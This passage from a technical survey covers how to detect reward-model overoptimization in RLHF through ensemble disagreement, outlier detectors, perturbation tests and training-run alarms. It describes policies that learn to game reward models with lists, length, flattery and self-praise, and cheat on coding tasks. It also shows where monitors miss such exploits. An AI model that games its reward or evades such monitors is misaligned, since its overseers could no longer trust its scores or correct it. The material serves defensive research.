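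Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures. Call their mistakes η₁ and η₂, and let ē be the mean error of the group. If both mistakes average zero and are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors, then

Cov(ē − η₁, ē − η₂) = Var(ē).

The other terms are zero because independent mistakes have zero covariance. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, the estimate from one outside measure rose to 1.63 as that measure became noisier, while the estimate from two stayed at about 0.62.

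Finding two measures with unrelated mistakes is harder. Afrin and Shihab tested two held-out reward models, one based on Llama and one on Mistral. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two measures that both track quality and err independently should correlate positively, so these two failed as outside measures on the open-ended prompts, which also lack answer keys.

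The method also needs a lot of data to give a guarantee. On mathematics, with 80 pairs of outputs and an answer key as one measure, the estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. The resulting limits on overstatement were uninformative in all 855 combinations tested. Shrinking the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. The allowance covers the worst case, so an estimate without a guarantee would need fewer pairs.

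Human ratings are the natural measure to check reward models against on open-ended prompts. If the aim is only to predict which output annotators would choose, one label per pair is enough to measure a reward model's accuracy directly. If the aim is to measure true quality and the labels are noisy, a second, independent measure matters. A second annotator wouldn't provide one if the same persuasive wrong answer fools both annotators.

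### How far training separates reward models

In the most informative experiment on reward models, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of text they saw, and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

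The reward models disagreed on outputs chosen for their high scores. When each model picked the best of 16 outputs, two models from different pretraining runs chose different outputs more than half the time. Models gave one another's choices higher scores when they shared the same pretraining, which suggests that these models also shared more errors.

The experimenters also sampled five outputs per prompt every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning and measured how similarly the reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty, and was lower between models with different pretraining. Part of the fall could have occurred because the policy's outputs may have become more alike in quality, which would give each model's private errors more influence on the rankings even if those errors hadn't grown.

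Despite this disagreement, the policy exploited some errors that the reward models shared. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected outputs in the dialogue data, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favor them. Yet about half of the policy's outputs were lists after training against the average score of five reward models with different pretraining. The same happened after training against three of the five models individually. In summarization, training against the average score doubled the length of the summaries. The summaries also copied more from the source text, as the longest sequence of characters that appeared in the same order in both, with gaps allowed, doubled in length. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

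Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move to outputs where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Combining reward models with different pretraining still helped. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, the outputs chosen by such a group beat the initial policy's outputs in 90% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% for a group that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for an average single model. The gold reward used to judge these comparisons was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. In reinforcement learning, evaluation by a separate language model that hadn't seen those data revealed more reward hacking than the gold reward did, so a gold reward can share the errors of the reward models it is used to check.

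### What ensembles prevented

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They fine-tuned five small reward models from the same pretrained model, varying only the head's initial weights and the order of the data, and used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

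One study compared three ways of combining the reward models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for the variance between the models. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, the last two methods showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three improved final results over a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the last two methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced its performance.

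These results show that a group of reward models can prevent a policy from exploiting errors that the models don't share, which noisy labels probably make larger. The results are less informative about shared errors, because the same gold reward generated the training labels and judged the policy. If it overrated lists, longer and more frequent lists would count as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and inspected the outputs themselves, which is how they found the tricks.

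Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance between the models' scores. It nearly tripled when the policy was trained on the mean score of models with clean labels, and rose about 2.5-fold when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels and a penalty for disagreement, it rose by only about 20%. Like rewards based on consensus, this penalty keeps the models in agreement whether or not the outputs are good.

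### Disagreement as a measure of error

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement among reward models predicts their mistakes. They fine-tuned groups of reward models on human comparisons of summaries. All the models started from the same pretrained language model but had different heads and different samples of the data. Another trained model generated the labels, so that the correct preference probabilities were known exactly. The rank correlation between the variance of a group's predictions and the group's error was about 0.25 with 3 models and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

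Gleave and Irving used disagreement among reward models to decide which comparisons people should label. After 4,096 labels, reward models trained on the comparisons with the most disagreement were no more accurate than models trained on random ones. The models' average predictions were still well calibrated, so a group of models can give reasonable probabilities overall without showing where it is wrong. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they shared their pretraining. Their test covered only summaries, and choosing comparisons may also have failed to help because random sampling already worked well on that task.

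In a small 2026 experiment, Afrin and Shihab trained policies on preference pairs from prompts with high disagreement and compared them with policies trained on pairs from random prompts. The policies trained on high-disagreement prompts did better in all three training runs, but the result is inconclusive because the 95% interval for the difference included zero.

How a developer measures disagreement also matters. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. Here are the average variances between the ten models on the RewardBench benchmark, where scores ran from 1 to 20:

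| Kind of prompt | Variance of the preferred output's score | Variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

On reasoning prompts, the models gave very different scores but almost identical margins. Most of the difference in scores came from offsets, which don't affect rankings. A developer interested in pair accuracy should therefore measure disagreement on margins or rankings. But the models' margins varied less on the hard chat prompts than on the ordinary ones, so low disagreement doesn't mean a comparison is easy.

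Banerjee and colleagues use the variance to make training more cautious, on the assumption that each model's errors are centered on the true reward. This assumption rules out a shared error. In the version of the method in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, the ideal policy multiplies an output's initial probability by a factor proportional to

e^(score / (β × variance)).

With β = 1 and a score of 1, the factor is about 2.7 if the variance is 1 and about 55 if it is 0.25. The method therefore pushes the policy less toward outputs that only some models overrate, but harder toward outputs that all the models overrate by the same amount. In experiments with 80 policies trained each way, the cautious policies' rewards from a separate reward model varied less. This result gives little evidence about errors that the separate model shares.

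### Correlated errors across model families

Even reward models from different companies seem to share many mistakes, though most of the evidence comes from language models that answer questions or act as judges.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors than models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Replacing the models in a group with more accurate ones could therefore make their errors less independent.

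Preference pairs have only one wrong answer, so the useful measure there is how often models are wrong on the same pairs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven families on 1,000 RewardBench pairs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.44, so their effective number was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99.

The majority vote was right on 92.7% of the pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached 99.5%.

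In another test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items but were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these items are ambiguous, so the human majority isn't always a clear standard, but the judges also shared errors on items where people mostly agreed.

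Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with an effective number of 1.93, down from 2.18 for all nine. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different families. Asking the judges to reason in writing raised the correlation further. Methods that estimate each judge's reliability hardly helped, even when they used the correct answers to set the weights.

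Models also shared errors in other tests. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models that answer questions about images. Their results had a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them, which made the whole group equivalent to fewer than 3 independent models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't show which one.

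Confidence is not a reliable way to detect these mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When models from both companies gave the same wrong answer, they tended to be confident in it. The sample was too small to establish that the models shared wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

None of these studies used reward models on a policy's outputs during training. Correlations could be higher there, because a mistake shared by all the models raises the group's average by its full size, while a mistake made by only one model raises it by less.

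### What to conclude from disagreement

Rising disagreement about rankings is evidence of error. If two reward models' disagreement rises from 10% of pairs to 40%, their highest possible average accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, by the limit given earlier. This applies whether the models have become worse or the pairs have become harder to rank.

Low disagreement between two reward models doesn't show that they are accurate, because they can make the same errors. Disagreement may fall because the policy now writes outputs that are easy to compare, or because it has learned to exploit an error that both models share.

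Developers can make a group of reward models more independent by building them on different pretrained models. *RewardUQ* found that a reward model's size and initialization affected its accuracy and calibration more than the choice of method for estimating uncertainty. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ systematically in the values they reward, even when trained on the same preference data. Combining the two wouldn't remove either bias, but some of their errors would show up as disagreements between them.

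Reward models with different names can still make the same errors, so the developer should measure how correlated their errors are on labeled pairs, preferably from a recent policy. In Kohli's tests, the estimated effective number of independent models settled after about 200 labeled items. For a group of nine, lowering the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise that number from 2.2 to 3.5. Adding a checker that works differently, such as a program that runs code or checks a calculation, may help more than adding another language model.

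Labels are also most useful where all the reward models could be wrong. To find these cases, a developer can compare the number of lists, the length and the missing numbers in the new and old outputs, which takes no labels. If lists have gone from 8% to 50% of outputs, the reward models' scores can't show whether people like lists as much as the scores imply. But 100 labels on pairs in which only one output is a list would be enough to estimate the reward models' accuracy on those pairs to within about ten percentage points.

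## Flagging individual outputs with outlier detectors and perturbation tests

The estimators described so far give one accuracy figure for a batch of pairs, or for each kind of output that the developer thought to define. Outlier detectors and perturbation tests work on single outputs, so they can help a developer who can collect only 100 labels decide which outputs people should look at. An outlier detector flags outputs that look unlike the source data, and a perturbation test flags outputs whose scores depend on something that shouldn't matter.

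### Unfamiliar outputs and wrongly scored ones

Outlier detectors measure how unfamiliar an output is, but the developer wants to know whether its score is wrong. The two often go together, because a reward model has learned less about text unlike its training data. Either can also occur alone:

| | Scored about right | Overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar and passes | A short, correct solution in the usual format | A polite answer in the usual style that rests on an invented fact |
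| Looks unfamiliar and gets flagged | A correct proof by a method the initial policy never used | A page that repeats one flattering sentence |

Flagging the correct proof is a harmful false alarm, because reinforcement learning is supposed to produce new and better outputs. If the developer penalizes flagged outputs, training discourages the proof along with the flattery. Missing the invented fact is worse, because training then reinforces it. The KL penalty makes such misses more likely, because it is smaller for an exploit in a familiar style than for a strange one.

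A detector can be informative and still raise many false alarms and miss most of the overrated outputs. Suppose it flags 200 of 1,000 outputs, and the reward model overrates 60 of the flagged outputs and 120 of the other 800. A flagged output is then twice as likely to be overrated as an unflagged one (30% against 15%), but 70% of the flags are false alarms, and the detector misses two thirds of the overrated outputs.

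### An energy score computed from rewards

The simplest detector needs only the reward model's scores. LeVine and colleagues adapted it in 2023 from image classification, where the energy score combines a classifier's raw scores for all the classes. For a pair of outputs it becomes

energy = −log(e^(r(a)) + e^(r(b))).

An input with low energy is treated as familiar. This makes sense in a classifier, because training raises a class's raw score for inputs that resemble its examples, which lowers their energy.

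One test measured how well the energy score could tell pairs of machine-translated summaries from the English originals. A randomly chosen translated pair had higher energy than a randomly chosen original pair 73% of the time (an AUROC of 73%, where 50% is chance). At a threshold that caught 95% of the translated pairs, the detector also flagged 71% of the originals. If one pair in ten were translated, only about 13% of the pairs flagged at that threshold would be translated ones. Translating the posts instead of the summaries gave an AUROC of 63%, and translating both gave 77%.

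The formula suits reward models badly because a reward model's score is supposed to measure how good an output is, not how closely it resembles the training data. If two outputs score 1.2 and −0.2, the energy is −1.42. If a trick adds 3 points to the first score, the energy falls to −4.21, so the pair looks more familiar than before. For a single output, the energy is −r, so the detector flags the lowest-scoring outputs, which reinforcement learning already discourages, and passes those that get high scores by exploiting the reward model.

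### Distance from the initial policy's outputs

A better detector can use the reward model's internal representation of an output. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, first changed the reward model so that unusual representations would mean more. Their model, InfoRM, passes everything through a narrow layer of 128 or 256 numbers before computing the score. For each number, the model chooses a bell curve and draws a value from it at random. Training minimizes

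Bradley-Terry loss + β × (KL for the preferred output + KL for the rejected output),

where each KL term measures how far an output's bell curves are from a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1. Encoding any detail of the text moves the curves away from the standard and raises the loss. The model therefore does best to keep only details that help it predict preferences. This design is called an information bottleneck.

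Detection then takes four steps:

1. Run many of the initial policy's outputs through InfoRM, and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their representations.
2. For a new output with representation s, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
3. Calculate how likely an ordinary output would be to lie at least that far from the mean. If the initial policy's representations are Gaussian, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each number in s.
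4. Flag the output if that probability is below 1%.

The share of outputs flagged is the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), which serves as a warning of overoptimization.

Mahalanobis distance divides each change by the usual variation in that direction. If one number normally varies by about 1 and another by about 0.1, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. Straight-line distance treats the two changes as equal, and in the paper's comparison it failed to separate good outputs from bad ones.

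Miao and colleagues tested the detector on 15 datasets, using four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had GPT-4 mark an output as hacked if it repeated itself, refused a harmless request out of caution or strayed far from the question. Hacked outputs lay much further from the initial policy's outputs than the trained policies' other outputs did. In runs against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping such a run when MOP rose produced a better policy than either training to the end or training with a KL penalty.

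All three defects on GPT-4's checklist make text look odd. The results therefore show that InfoRM detects outputs that are both strange and bad, like the repeated flattery in the table, but they are little evidence that it would detect invented facts in ordinary prose. Outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked outputs in the representation of an ordinary reward model, which lacks InfoRM's bottleneck, so a developer would have to train an InfoRM. The InfoRM does not have to supply the reward, since in these experiments it also monitored policies trained against other reward models.

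MOP should be about 1% when nothing has changed. The paper removes extreme initial outputs to make the rest look more Gaussian, which can raise this baseline, so a developer should measure it on initial outputs left out of step 1. The test can also be insensitive to a consistent change. With 128 numbers per output, D² averages 128 for ordinary outputs, and the 1% threshold is about 168. If training moves every output by three standard deviations in one direction, D² rises by only 9 on average, and MOP goes from 1% to about 4%. Comparing the average representation of a few dozen new outputs with μ would reveal such a shift much more clearly, though it wouldn't identify which outputs to distrust.

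### Predicting the reward model's hidden states

Another way to measure familiarity is to train a second network on ordinary outputs and see where its predictions are poor. Researchers in reinforcement learning have used this idea to reward exploration, giving an agent a bonus for situations the network predicts badly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) turns that bonus into a penalty.

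One method trains a smaller network to predict the hidden state after the tenth layer of the frozen reward model. Both networks read the same prompt and output. The training data are unlabeled outputs that the language model wrote for ordinary prompts. At test time, a large squared prediction error marks an output as unfamiliar, and the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward.

The test used best-of-n sampling with a 3-billion-parameter language model. The small network was trained only on school math problems from GSM8K. The table gives the share of correct answers when each method chose among 512 samples.

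| Choose the answer with | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| The greatest familiarity | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| The best combined score | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, choosing by reward alone reached 79.3% with fewer samples and then declined, so the correction prevented most of the overoptimization. On the other two datasets, choosing by familiarity alone did better than combining it with the reward.

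Format probably explains part of this. The prompt required the final number to follow a particular marker, and outputs that didn't follow this format tended to look unfamiliar. In one example, the highest-rewarded of 1,000 answers was long, wrong and missing the marker, and the correction moved it to 996th place. BigBench-Hard includes many multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing would score well above 1.7%, so the reward model was probably choosing many answers that the grader couldn't read.

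The same mechanism also rejects good outputs. Yu and colleagues observe that on easier problems most outputs contain the right answer, but some don't follow the required format, and choosing by familiarity filters those out. This helps when the grader requires that format, but it also discards unfamiliar outputs that would be good for a person who only wants the right answer.

The detector's performance depends on what its small network predicts and on the network's size. When the network predicted the outputs of a random network, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 samples was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's hidden states. A larger network predicted the hidden states more closely but gave slightly worse results, apparently because it also predicted them well for unusual outputs. Low prediction error on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor guide to choosing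 the network.

The paper also proves that the correction helps in a simplified linear model, where the reward model is exactly right about the features that vary among ordinary outputs and wrong only about the rest. Under that assumption, every error comes from something unfamiliar, so the theorem does not cover exploits that look familiar.

### Learned score variance

A reward model can also learn to estimate its own uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025, *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*) trained a model (PURM) that gives each output a Gaussian distribution of possible scores, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Under PURM, the probability that people prefer output a to output b is the average of sigmoid(z), where z is Gaussian with mean μ(a) − μ(b) and variance σ(a)² + σ(b)².

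The model learns the widths from ordinary preference labels. If two outputs' means differ by 2 points and the curves are very narrow, the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring output is 88%. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2, the probability is about 78%. Widening the curves this much reduces the loss from 2.1 to 1.5 if people preferred the lower-scoring output, but raises it from 0.13 to 0.25 if the model was right. Training therefore widens the curves where the model's predictions contradict the labels. This loss does not train the model to widen them for outputs it has never seen.

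PURM doesn't use the width directly as its uncertainty. It measures how much an output's curve overlaps with those of other outputs, averaged over many of them:

overlap = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

An exploit that scores far above the policy's other outputs would therefore count as a confident judgment, at least until the other outputs scored as high. If every σ is 1, an output with the same mean as the others has an overlap of 1, while one that scores 4 points above them has an overlap of 0.14. In reinforcement learning, PURM subtracts 10 times the overlap from the reward, so the high scorer loses 1.4 points and the others lose 10. A very wide curve can also look certain, since a curve five times as wide as the others has an overlap of only 0.62 at the same mean.

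Sun and colleagues checked the measure on whole datasets. Average uncertainty rose as they flipped more of the training labels, up to half of them, and it was higher on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than on English chat. Each average measures the overlap among a dataset's own outputs, so a high value may only mean that the scores lie close together, and it doesn't show that the model is wrong about particular outputs.

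PURM did help in training. With PURM, a 3-billion-parameter policy's win rate against GPT-4o's answers peaked at 54.7% at step 960, compared with 49.1% at step 640 with an ordinary reward model. The best of three reward model ensembles reached 50.3%. Without the penalty, PURM did about as well as the ordinary reward model, so most of the gain came from the penalty.

### The policy's own hidden states

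*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* introduces R2M, a method that feeds the policy's internal states into the reward model. The paper found that two outputs with the same preference label had more similar hidden states in the policy than two outputs with different labels, and that this gap grew in deeper layers. R2M adds a small attention module that combines the policy's last-layer states with the reward model's own representation. R2M retrains this module and the final scoring layer after each policy update.

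R2M changes the reward model's score but doesn't flag individual outputs. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the unmodified reward model was 72.3% accurate, while R2M reached 77.4% after training alongside one policy and 78.6% after training alongside another. Replacing the policy's states with random noise lowered one policy's win rate on a chat benchmark from 34.5% to 25.4%, so the states contributed to the improvement in training.

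However, R2M gets its new training labels from its own scores. For each prompt, it treats the highest-scoring output as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. If the policy has found an exploit, the exploit will often score highest, and retraining will make the reward model more confident in it. The accuracy figures come from a public test set, so they don't show whether this happened on the policy's new outputs. R2M is also designed to widen the gaps between scores, so a developer who uses it would have to refit any confidence estimator.

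An outlier detector such as the Mahalanobis test could use the policy's hidden states as input. The developer would then need to run old and new outputs through the same frozen copy of the policy. Otherwise, the states would differ partly because the network had changed.

### Better policies as evidence for a detector

Most of these studies evaluate a method by the policy or answers it produces, but good results there are only weak evidence that the detector finds scoring errors. Penalizing unfamiliar outputs keeps a policy near its starting point, as the KL penalty does, and this can delay overoptimization even if the detector can't distinguish good new outputs from bad ones.

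Miao and colleagues also used their distance as a penalty. They trained one policy with the distance penalty and another with a KL penalty, both against InfoRM, and had GPT-4 compare the results. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the distance penalty won 57% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and lost 13%. On harmlessness prompts it won 30% and lost 24%. On helpfulness, at least, the distance penalty seems to restrict useful changes less than the KL penalty does. But the comparison doesn't measure what share of flagged outputs the reward model had overrated, or how many overrated outputs went unflagged.

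Using a detector as a penalty also makes it unreliable as a monitor, just as rewarding consensus makes agreement between models an unreliable sign of accuracy. A policy trained to stay close to the initial outputs will have a low MOP whether or not the reward model scores its outputs accurately.

### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test checks whether the reward model is responding to a feature that shouldn't affect an output's quality. The developer changes that feature, scores the output again, and flags it if the score moves more than it typically does when the initial policy's outputs are edited the same way. For instance, a developer could turn a list into paragraphs, remove compliments to the user or replace a confident tone with a neutral one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), names excessive length, flattery, politeness and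 formatting as typical features that policies exaggerate, so these are good ones to test first.

In a pair, the test can do more than raise suspicion. Suppose the reward model ranks output a above output b, but ranks an edited version of a below b. If the edit made no difference to quality, exactly one of those rankings is wrong. It follows that

error rate on the original pairs ≥ share of rankings that flip − error rate on the edited pairs.

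In the earlier example of an overrated closing summary, the reward model always prefers the output with the summary, so it is right in only 10% of the pairs where one output has it. Suppose the developer deletes the summary without affecting quality, and the reward model again ranks 75% of these pairs correctly. It now prefers the other output in 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70% of the pairs, so those rankings flip. The error rate on the original pairs must be at least 70% − 25% = 45%.

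When half of the policy's outputs use the trick, these pairs make up half of all pairs, so overall accuracy is at most 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 75% = 65%. The true accuracy is 42.5%, and the ATC estimate was 87.5%. The perturbation test therefore detects, without new labels, a loss of accuracy that does not show in the margins. It also works when every available reward model shares the error, because it compares a reward model with itself.

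The edit has to leave the output's quality unchanged, but few edits do. Shortening an answer may remove something useful, and turning a list of instructions into a paragraph may make them harder to follow. A language model that rewrites the output may also correct mistakes or add its own habits. Developers can check for these changes by having people compare a sample of original outputs with the edited versions. They can also make a control edit, such as rewording outputs without removing the feature, to measure how much rewriting alone changes the score.

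A stable score can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward model may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. Turning the fabricated argument from a list into paragraphs would leave its score unchanged, so it would pass the perturbation test. Another test makes a change that should lower quality, such as deleting a necessary step from a correct proof. If the score barely falls, the reward model isn't checking that step. This test also requires some evidence that the original was correct, because damaging an already worthless argument may not make it worse.

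### From flagged outputs to pair accuracy

The share of outputs flagged bounds the reward model's accuracy, as do old data that cover only some of the new pairs, but it isn't an error rate. If an outlier detector flags 10% of outputs, 19% of random pairs contain at least one flagged output. If the reward model ranks 80% of the remaining pairs correctly, as it did on similar old pairs, its overall accuracy is between 65% and 84%.

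Labeling 100 randomly chosen flagged pairs can narrow that range to about two points either way. The 80% for the other pairs is still an assumption, and it is too high if the policy exploits the reward model with outputs that look familiar, so the developer should also label a random sample of the unflagged pairs.

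## Testing an estimator on training runs and setting an alarm

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied ATC, DoC or ALine during a reinforcement learning run and compared the estimates with the reward model's measured accuracy. The evidence for these methods comes from classifiers and fixed preference data.

The mathematics run of Agnihotri and Kapoor comes closest to a direct test. Their judge's average reward serves as a label-free estimate of the share of answers the policy gets right. This estimate was 4 to 6 points too low throughout the run. A developer who measured the gap at the start and added it back, as DoC does, would therefore have been off by at most about 2 points later on. With the next-word judge, the error would have been at most about 4 points.

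Those figures measure the policy's accuracy, but the estimators are supposed to track the judge's. The policy also never found an exploit in that run. On the hard problems, the judge's score was 11 points too high, so applying the main run's correction there would have made the estimate worse.

### A test with a gold reward

A proper test needs a training run in which a gold reward scores the outputs without influencing the policy. It could have five steps:

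1. Have the gold reward label pairs from the initial policy. Use those labels to fit everything the estimators need, such as the ATC threshold, and change nothing afterward.
2. Train the policy against the reward model, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps.
3. At each checkpoint, sample two outputs for each of 2,000 prompts. Also pair one of them with a stored output of the initial policy, since the two kinds of pair can give very different accuracies.
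4. Compute every estimate without the gold reward.
5. Have the gold reward label the new pairs. With 2,000 pairs, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about one point.

Four measurements would then show how useful each estimator is:

- the average error of the estimates, in percentage points;
- the rank correlation over time between estimated and measured accuracy;
- the lead time, which is the number of steps between an alarm and the peak of the gold reward;
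- the share of healthy runs in which the alarm goes off.

The estimator should have to outperform a trivial baseline, such as assuming that accuracy never changes. In the earlier example of an overrated trick, that assumption would give an average error of 12.6 points. ATC's estimates for pairs of current outputs have an average error of 17.4 points and a rank correlation of −1 with the true accuracy.

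A high rank correlation can also mislead. If accuracy falls steadily during a run, the step number alone ranks the checkpoints perfectly, and so does anything else that changes steadily, such as output length. Comparing different runs at the same step avoids this problem.

An alarm's lead time is the number of steps between it and the gold score's peak, which can be hard to locate. In the medical run of Yang and colleagues, the gold score peaked near step 240, so an alarm at step 180 would have had a lead time of about 60 steps. But the gold score averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, only 3 points below its peak. Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated one checkpoint twice on the same 500 problems and got 74.85% and 73.90%. With that much noise and such a slow decline, the highest measurement can easily be some distance from the true peak, so the gold curve should be smooth before it is used to locate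 the peak.

One run per setting isn't enough either. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs in which small language models learned to cheat on coding problems. They recorded the step at which each model cheated in half of its outputs. Among runs that differed only in their random seed, the medians of two separate groups of five differed by 24% on average. The 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU hours, or 28 per run, so ten runs per setting should be feasible with small models.

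Measuring the false-alarm rate takes more runs. If an alarm never goes off in ten healthy runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% at the same confidence takes 59 healthy runs without a false alarm.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides much of what such a test requires. In its setup, CHERRL, one language model judge grades each output against a rubric. A second judge checks for a chosen quirk, such as an answer that praises itself, and adds 0.5 to the reward when it finds one. The policy trains on the total, while the first judge's grade serves as the gold reward. In six of eight settings the policy learned to exploit the quirk, starting between steps 68 and 478.

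Even when the quirk is known, the starting point depends on how it is defined. Wang and colleagues required both a gap between the two rewards and a minimum share of high-scoring outputs with the quirk, and they tried 12 combinations of thresholds. In five of the six runs, all the combinations gave starting points within 46 steps of each other. In the sixth, where the quirk was a particular three-part format, the starting points ranged from step 301 to step 443.

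They then tested detectors that had the prompts, outputs, rubrics and training scores but not the gold reward. The best detector, a language model agent that could write and run its own analyses, missed the reference starting point by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that judged sampled steps one at a time raised no alarm in three of the six runs.

These results don't measure lead time, because the agent read the log of a finished run and could compare early outputs with late ones. They also don't measure the false-alarm rate, because the policy learned the quirk in all six test runs. The two settings where the policy didn't learn it were left out, but would have been natural choices for healthy runs. The accuracy estimators would be fairly easy to add to this setup, because the first judge's grades already rank the outputs in every pair.

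### When the gold reward makes the same mistakes

A gold reward that shares the reward model's errors can make a useless estimator look perfect. Suppose half of the policy's outputs use the overrated trick, and the gold reward overrates it too. The gold reward then agrees with the reward model on every pair where only one output uses the trick. The reward model's accuracy measured against the gold reward is 87.5%, exactly what ATC estimates, but its accuracy measured against human preferences would be 42.5%.

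CHERRL only partly avoids this. Both of its judges use the same language model, so the "clean" grades contain whatever other biases that model has. Its downstream tests also show that an exploit can raise scores from an outside judge. The policy that learned to praise itself when trained on the instruction-following data fell from 31.7% to 23.7% on a strict instruction-following test, whereas training without the quirk raised the score to 33.3%. But on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored 10.5, against 10.3 before training and 8.5 for the policy trained without the quirk.

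The gold reward should therefore come from a different model family and different preference data, or from an answer key where one exists. Two outside measures with unrelated mistakes would be better. Because such measures are hard to find, the test also needs about 400 human labels at each of at least three checkpoints, including the first, the last and one near the peak in gold reward.

### From an estimate to an alarm

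To turn an estimate into an alarm, a developer has to decide how much change is normal, using early checkpoints as a baseline. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs, recommends a warning when the number of turns an agent takes per episode exceeds about 1.5 times its baseline. In the runs behind this rule, the reward fell about 15 steps after the turn count jumped. But reward rises when a policy exploits its reward model, so an alarm that predicts a fall in reward may not detect exploitation.

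Suppose the ATC estimate varies among early checkpoints with a standard deviation of one point, and the developer sets the alarm threshold at three points. In the earlier example, the alarm would go off by the time 10% of outputs use the trick. At that point, the estimate has risen from 75% to 79.5% and accuracy has fallen by 12 points. The alarm works here only if it responds to rises as well as falls.

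The same threshold would also trigger an alarm in a healthy run whose outputs become more alike, because shrinking margins lower the estimate. A developer can use early checkpoints to measure how much the estimate varies by chance, but can learn how far it normally drifts over a whole run only from earlier runs that turned out well. Without such runs, an alarm justifies collecting labels but is a poor reason to stop training.

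The alarm should also track each kind of output separately. If code makes up a tenth of the outputs, a 10-point fall in accuracy on code lowers overall accuracy by only one point. Separate tracking does cause more false alarms. With ten kinds of output and a 1% chance of a false alarm for each, about 10% of checkpoints would set off at least one.

Merging several warning signs into a single score tends to lose information. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), policies with more conservative initial training wrote outputs closer to the reward model's training data, which a familiarity detector would score as lower risk. But uncertainty within the group of reward models rose, so an average of the two signals could have stayed flat. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a score for how lawyerly an answer looks combined several surface features, but length set the scale, so the score measured almost nothing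 except length.

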